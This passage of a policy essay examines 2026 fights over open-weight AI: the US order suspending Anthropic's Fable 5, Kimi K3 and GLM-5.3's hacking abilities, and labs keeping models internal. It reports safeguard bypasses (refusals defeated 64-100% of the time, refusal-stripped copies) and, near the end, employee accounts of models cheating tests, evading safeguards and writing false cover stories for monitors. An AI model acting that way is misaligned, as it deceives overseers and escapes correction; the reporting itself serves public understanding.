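| July 2026 | Backed open-source AI abroad while threatening sanctions over Kimi K3 | Both |
| August 2026 | Wrote a review framework that leaves released open models alone | Wider |

### Two presidents decline to restrict open weights

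In 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful models with public weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions. The agency did not rule out restrictions on future models, and it advised the government to collect evidence of marginal risk and be ready to act on it.

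In its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights because nobody can contain them after publication (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A lab might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule.

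In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the US government encouraged open models, which it described as useful to startups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data. It also hoped that American open models would become standard around the world. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its models.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the White House had specifically disclaimed mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that both the US and the UK had reviewed the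 model beforehand.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials after its researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The call was surprising because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It covered every foreign national, including people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could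 not check its users' nationalities, so it cut everyone off, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The company argued against withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason, since the same rule would stop almost every new release in the industry if the government applied it evenly. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear standards and a fair process.

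David Sacks, giving the administration's side, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order kept British and Japanese defenders from getting help that Moonshot, a Beijing company, could still give them. The government may have known more than it published. Tech Policy Press mentions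 a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

Some people suspected that the order was revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." But it is unfair to punish a company for disclosing risks, since other labs could conclude that they should keep quiet about theirs.

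### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department probably issued the June order under its power to tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

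Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the department could lawfully control. Weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a rule about weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. The department could also treat dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, as exports. That would justify a complete ban on foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was disputed. Remote use of American software has not traditionally counted as an export, but the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to change this.

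Hosted access was considered the cautious choice because the developer could cut off a dangerous user. In June the government used the same control to cut off every user, which it could not have done with a model whose weights were already public.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 names. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

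The new classifier that Anthropic had trained blocked Amazon's technique but interrupted harmless programming work more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious weaknesses. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for how serious a weakness is. A weakness would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little skill to use and was easy to discover.

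Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of its promises extended existing practice. Still, the order produced a visible change in under three weeks. Public critics, who cannot switch off a company's best product, have rarely achieved that.

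### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 about a month after the company began showing the model to officials. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

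On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said such a process should not become normal, because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. A competitor had just lost its two best models in an afternoon, so it is hard to know how freely OpenAI agreed.

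OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the two-week delay made the model safer. The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the administration was pursuing only Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

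A week later, on 16 July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest version, in blind tests of website programming, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks responded by warning against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria". Yet five weeks earlier he had defended the order against Anthropic, a letter that switched off a model overnight. That was also a bureaucratic control, even if, as Sacks could argue, it concerned one known weakness.

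Other officials wanted to keep Chinese models out. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred light regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder. The options included security warnings, sanctions, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security failures. K3 and a change of White House staff revived these plans. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that a ban on the most advanced Chinese models was possible.

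A ban would have affected many American businesses. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Most users wanted a cheap model for routine work. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to sell shares to the public, stood to gain from a ban. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies lobbied for one every few months. Amodei and the signatories of the July letter, including OpenAI, publicly opposed a ban.

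The administration's public complaint was about distillation. In April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, promised to act against foreign companies that exploited American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July, he accused Moonshot of running a secret, large-scale operation to distil American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

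Moonshot may well have distilled American models, but that would not make K3 a copy. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. His view is more credible because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out, so its answers could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot would have had much longer to use older Claude models.

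On 23 July, as these threats became public, the United States, China and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies signed a statement in Chengdu. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reported that it backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" and respect for intellectual property. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that American officials would reconcile the two positions by defending open weights in general and punishing companies for stealing technology.

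The ban then stalled. The administration finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them, and officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. In October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* which models the framework covered. On 4 November, Meyers et al. (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like. By early December, the administration had not announced a general ban or, as far as public reports show, sanctions on Moonshot.

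### What could a ban achieve?

One tool that officials considered is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Adding Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology and train a successor to K3, but would not by itself stop an American company from using K3 files it already has.

Amodei objected to a ban on using the model because it would mostly bind legitimate businesses. A ban would also have kept Hugging Face from using the Chinese model that helped it investigate the July break-in, which is partly why Uren opposes an outright ban. Companies can run K3 on their own hardware, so fear of Chinese spying is a better argument against Moonshot's hosted service than against its weights. A model running on a private machine could still write insecure code or repeat propaganda.

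*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety tests for all AI models, including Chinese ones. The tests could be enforced for businesses, because a few large cloud companies host most of the models businesses use and could refuse to host any that failed. But the tests would not stop someone from privately downloading a model that failed.

American export rules have a similar limit. They could stop an American lab from publishing a dangerous model, but only before it did so. An essay in Just Security argues that if the government instead required labs to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, the requirement would destroy open access without reliably keeping the files from foreign adversaries. Another Just Security essay warns that shutting down American open models would send the rest of the world to Chinese ones. The courts might also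 object. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unsettled whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still help if governments apply them in the right places. The most likely places are the supply of chips, the decision to publish and the large hosting companies. A government can slow the spread of a capability at any of these points, but it has to decide that a model is dangerous before the public evidence is available.

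### China wants openness and control

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Many observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi's next principle was to keep AI secure and controllable, and that he ended with a call to guard against losing control of it. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models.

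Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered K3 an acceptable risk. Webster writes that China benefits because open models spread Chinese technology and goodwill, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American services. A product director at Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" for people to use its models.

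Webster doubts Western commentators' common prediction that the Communist Party will close these models once dissidents start using them, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach other people. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese targets a more plausible trigger. American and British government testers had found recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking, which may be why Beijing had not acted. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models, but Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August.

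### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act places fewer requirements on developers of open models than on developers of closed ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a genuinely open licence does not have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must provide to regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

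The exemption from documentation ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token of text. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would exceed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed its total, but that is a plausible amount for a model of this size. Developers of models above the threshold have to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

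European law comes closer than American policy to Amodei's wish for equal rules, and it applies to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. The law is weaker after a model is released. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, but Moonshot could not retrieve copies of K3 from people's computers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules are not equipped for this problem.

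### The fear of being cut off

The June order alarmed countries that rely on American models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to build more of its own AI. *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling* (Tong, 2026) describes panic over the United States using AI models as a weapon. A Lawfare essay argues that withholding models from other countries will not keep the United States ahead.

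These fears strengthen the case for open weights, because a government or hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington decides. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares this to owning rather than renting, though its author works for Reflection, which develops open models. The comparison applies to a model that a country already has, but not to the next one. Another Lawfare essay warns that China could use open models to make other countries dependent on it. If Beijing stopped further releases, those countries would be left with an increasingly outdated model.

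Governments would also need servers to run K3. A ministry that rents American servers could lose access to them under a US order, and one that buys its own will probably want Nvidia chips, whose export the United States also controls. Training a domestic model would reduce dependence on foreign developers but require even more chips.

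## Have open weights caused the harm that critics predicted?

Governments have based their arguments about open models mostly on predictions. By December 2026, people had been able to download capable image generators for four years, and a language model that can write working attacks on a web browser for three months. That is long enough to check some of the predictions. Open weights have clearly contributed to the spread of abusive sexual images. Their effect on hacking is still uncertain, and there are no public reports of anyone using them in a biological attack.

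### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models and older tools such as search engines already make possible. In their framework, an assessor first names the threat, then works out how much of the harm already happens and how well existing defences stop it. The assessor then has to show what the open model adds and how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

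Suppose criminals hack 1,000 small businesses in a year. An open-weight model is then released, and the next year they hack 1,150, using the model in 600 of those attacks, according to investigators. News reports will focus on the 600, but if nothing else changed, the model added 150 attacks. The criminals would probably have carried out the other 450 with other tools.

Many other things change in the year after a model's weights are released, including the closed models that criminals can also use. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the release, so people who agree on every reported attack can still disagree about how much risk the release added.

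### Sexual images

The evidence of added harm is strongest for sexual images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged almost 3,000 illegal in Britain. The charity reported that offenders could download everything they needed and make as many images as they wanted offline, where nobody could detect them.

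Open weights mattered here because users could switch off the filter, as they had with Stable Diffusion, and fine-tune the model on photographs of a particular person.

Hosted models can cause similar harm if the company allows it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI restricted the feature after governments objected, but Stability AI could not restrict copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

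### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

The recent argument about hacking is largely about GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 with a warning that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners.

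Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so many more people can afford to run it.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is useful to defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some about 40 years old. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, it scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

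GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks. Baptista and Chen reported that it scored 54.4% on the ExploitBench test, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a separate test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. These results are mildly reassuring, because attackers need working exploits more than defenders do.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to The Decoder, it scores a model's progress through five levels, the highest of which is running any command on the target. A model can therefore earn a fair score without completing an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% when CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it. But in a joint American and British test, it completed none of the 41 attacks, while the best closed models completed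 about 20.

### What outside testers found

On 17 September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published twelve days later, concluded that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could.

In less than five months, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). Each model probably had ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The difference of six successes could easily be chance.

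Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. It also reports that people were already sharing copies with the refusals removed.

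Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had spent the summer arguing for compulsory tests of open models, so its findings need checking. Other testers broadly agree about the model's ability. CAISI had reached its conclusion before Anthropic did. Irregular, a security research company, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, though behind the leading closed ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

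The comparison of safeguards has limited use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already noted that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. The failure rate matters more for people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model or who use GLM-5.3 through someone else's service.

Z.ai had said it would use the two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic's results suggest that it made little progress. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had been no better, refusing none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The delay probably did more good by giving the security partners time to look for flaws.

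### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Critics had predicted serious harm from a model like this. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicted more specifically that criminals with private models would manage teams of hacking agents, which would break into networks and spread through them with only occasional human attention.

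Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, and that more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but that this would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger.

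Lambert was right to treat the warnings as predictions that could fail. But the lack of much harm in September is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done, because defenders had spent the months in between using Mythos Preview and other models to find and repair flaws. An April leak would have given attackers the same model before most of that work began.

Two weeks after his post, on 21 and 22 October, developers disclosed a run of serious flaws in widely used software. People in the industry called it "Black October". One flaw, named PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on web servers without logging in. Another had been in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code, since 2014, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026).

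In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability instead of disaster, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written in April that Mythos would cause "chaos" by giving attackers unknown flaws in almost all software.

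Lambert also explained why finding a flaw often does no harm by itself. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computers of people who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get the right people to visit the site before Mozilla fixed the flaw and users installed the update.

### The attacks of October

Some of the October reports described actual attacks. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that ransomware groups used AI agents, with people approving the steps, against an estimated 62 organisations. Other attackers used PHP2Shell to reach password data at a European government body, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions signs of AI agents in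 that attack too. These attacks look much like what Saxe predicted.

Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for breaking into the software company ConnectWise. The group had used ARTEX, an open framework for automated penetration testing, against more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customers, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours, Le Fil IA reports. ARTEX is software that directs a model, so the fact that it is open doesn't show whether the model's weights were open too.

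At the end of October, Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers of stealing billions. Lambert considered this weak evidence of a new danger, since criminals were robbing such exchanges long before they had capable AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, judged that there had been no major damage so far because security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins, but he did not expect that to last.

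Criminals also use closed models. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that a group called CyberXero used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a campaign that stole more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. The group also got into the control panels of 429 websites. If criminals can do this with a closed, monitored product, an open model may have added nothing to an attack of similar difficulty.

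### Why attribution is difficult

When someone misuses a hosted model, the provider has a record of the requests and can publish what it finds. Only the attacker has those records when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. Investigators can see the commands that reached the victim's network, but several different models could have written them. The ransomware groups are an exception because they left some of their own servers exposed, which allowed researchers to study their methods.

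Suppose investigators can identify the model used in one attack out of 20. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 20 separate attacks, there would be about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that nobody had identified it in any of them. A fair amount of misuse could therefore go unattributed, particularly in the first weeks, when many victims do not yet know that anyone has broken in.

The public record counts against the most extreme predictions, that GLM-5.3 would cause an immediate disaster. If attackers had shut down a country's hospitals or power supply, the public would have known, whichever model they used, and by the end of October that had not happened. The record is little help, however, in judging whether GLM-5.3 has increased fraud, theft and ransomware.

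A rise in attacks would be hard to interpret too, because closed models also improved in the autumn and security companies were looking harder for signs of AI. Researchers could learn more by comparing attacks on software before and after an open model became able to exploit it, or by searching seized computers for model files.

### How far behind are open models?

People who want labs to withhold strong models need to know how soon an open model will catch up. Researchers usually measure this lag by testing an open model and finding when the best closed model first had a similar score on the same tests.

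AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British government's estimate as of July, before GLM-5.3 was released. CAISI made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, used a hacking index from Epoch AI, which also publishes an index of general ability. Sebastian Raschka's December estimate used general test scores from the company Artificial Analysis.

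| Estimate | Ability measured | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January | General | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December | General | Best Chinese model | About 3 months |

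The estimates differ only partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI's figures show open models further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Even within hacking, AISI measured different gaps on short tasks and on long simulated attacks. A single strong release, open or closed, can also change the gap within weeks.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also differ in which closed models they count. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but less than three months after Fable 5, the first model of that strength the public could buy, went on sale. Raschka compared open models only with publicly available closed ones, which tends to make the gap look shorter.

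AISI found that the gap in hacking had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it had narrowed by July. Barry's later figure does not necessarily mean that the gap widened again, because Epoch AI used a different set of tests.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a withheld model finds 10,000 serious flaws and maintainers can repair 300 a week. They will have repaired 6,000 if an equally capable open model appears after 20 weeks, or 3,600 if it appears after 12. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would give them time to repair 600. Withholding a model helps only to the extent that defenders use the time, and doubling the speed of repairs does as much good as doubling the delay.

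A lab that withholds a model does not control how soon other companies build a similar one. Anthropic had expected others to need six to twelve months to build models like Mythos, but Z.ai took less time. AISI warned that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder.

Tom Uren, a security writer, went further in Lawfare in June, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." He wanted governments to put less effort into export bans and mandatory safeguards, and more into securing their own and private companies' systems. He is right that withholding models cannot work forever, but better security would also make each temporary head start more useful.

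A delay of a few months would help much less against a pandemic virus, the example Amodei gave in July, because defences take years to develop. Withholding a model with dangerous biological abilities would give little protection if a rival published a similar one five months later. For such models, either every capable developer has to withhold the weights, or developers need a way to publish them without the dangerous knowledge.

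### Can developers make open weights safer?

The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and other organisations. They removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small AI model to select which to drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

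The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

This shows that a developer can build some protection into the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker could make up for part of the missing knowledge with a search tool and the right documents. The models were also small, with about a four-hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3. A larger model might infer more of what its developers had removed.

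Filtering training data is a poor way to keep a model from learning to hack. A model learns to attack software largely by learning how software works, and removing that material would ruin the model for programmers. Developers can choose not to train a model specifically to find flaws, but Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to do this, and defenders benefit from the result.

Modular training, which Amodei mentioned in July, would let a developer withhold a model's dangerous knowledge and publish the rest. Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues tested one version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a project connected with Anthropic. During training, they directed what the model learned from certain documents into a reserved set of weights, which they later deleted. A lab could use this method to offer vetted biologists the complete model through a hosted service and let everyone else download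 the reduced version, without training two models.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took about seven times as much fine-tuning as when they used an existing method to suppress it after training. Their method also worked better than ordinary filtering when some documents were mislabeled, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

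That model had only 254 million weights, about twice as many as the smallest GPT-2, and the test used ordinary biology as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. It is unclear whether the separation would hold in a frontier model, where knowledge of biology, chemistry and medicine overlaps much more. A developer would also have to keep the deleted weights secret, because anyone who stole them could restore the complete model.

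## Should the strongest models stay inside the company?

A developer that trusts none of these methods can keep a model to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic disclosed in August. It was more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write code, run agents and generate data, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models that it never intends to release, so danger may not have been why it kept Model 2 internal.

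Keeping the strongest models inside the company restricts access more than any other policy, but it satisfies neither camp. People who want access get none, and many who want caution worry at least as much about what a lab does with a powerful model as about what its customers might do.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these stronger models safely.

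The main concern in the sources was control. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. The strongest models had also hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Both problems would remain even if no customer used the models.

Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. One suggestion was to sell products for business or science without giving customers the full model. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

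OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of employees agreed with them. But over 1,200 employees of frontier labs had already put their names to a related concern in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Internal-only use would not satisfy the signatories, because a lab could stop releasing models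 and still speed up its research.

### What a lab prevents by holding back

Only people the company has chosen can use an internal model, so outside criminals cannot look for ways past its safeguards and competitors cannot distil it.

Keeping a model internal also makes it harder to steal. A company that sells a popular model usually runs it in many data centres, some belonging to cloud partners, and spies could try to steal the weights from any of them. An internal model needs fewer copies, but these still need strong protection, and a thief might get a version with fewer refusals than the public one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

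The public can still benefit from a model that stays inside the company. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check the proof without the model, but they can't choose which problem it works on next.

These protections matter most until rivals catch up, so withholding a model temporarily may achieve most of what withholding it permanently would. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, but released it later.

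### The lab keeps the advantage

A secret model can be very valuable to the company that has it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it and gave selected defenders access. Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used it, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). If that figure is even roughly right, those six weeks gave Anthropic a useful head start.

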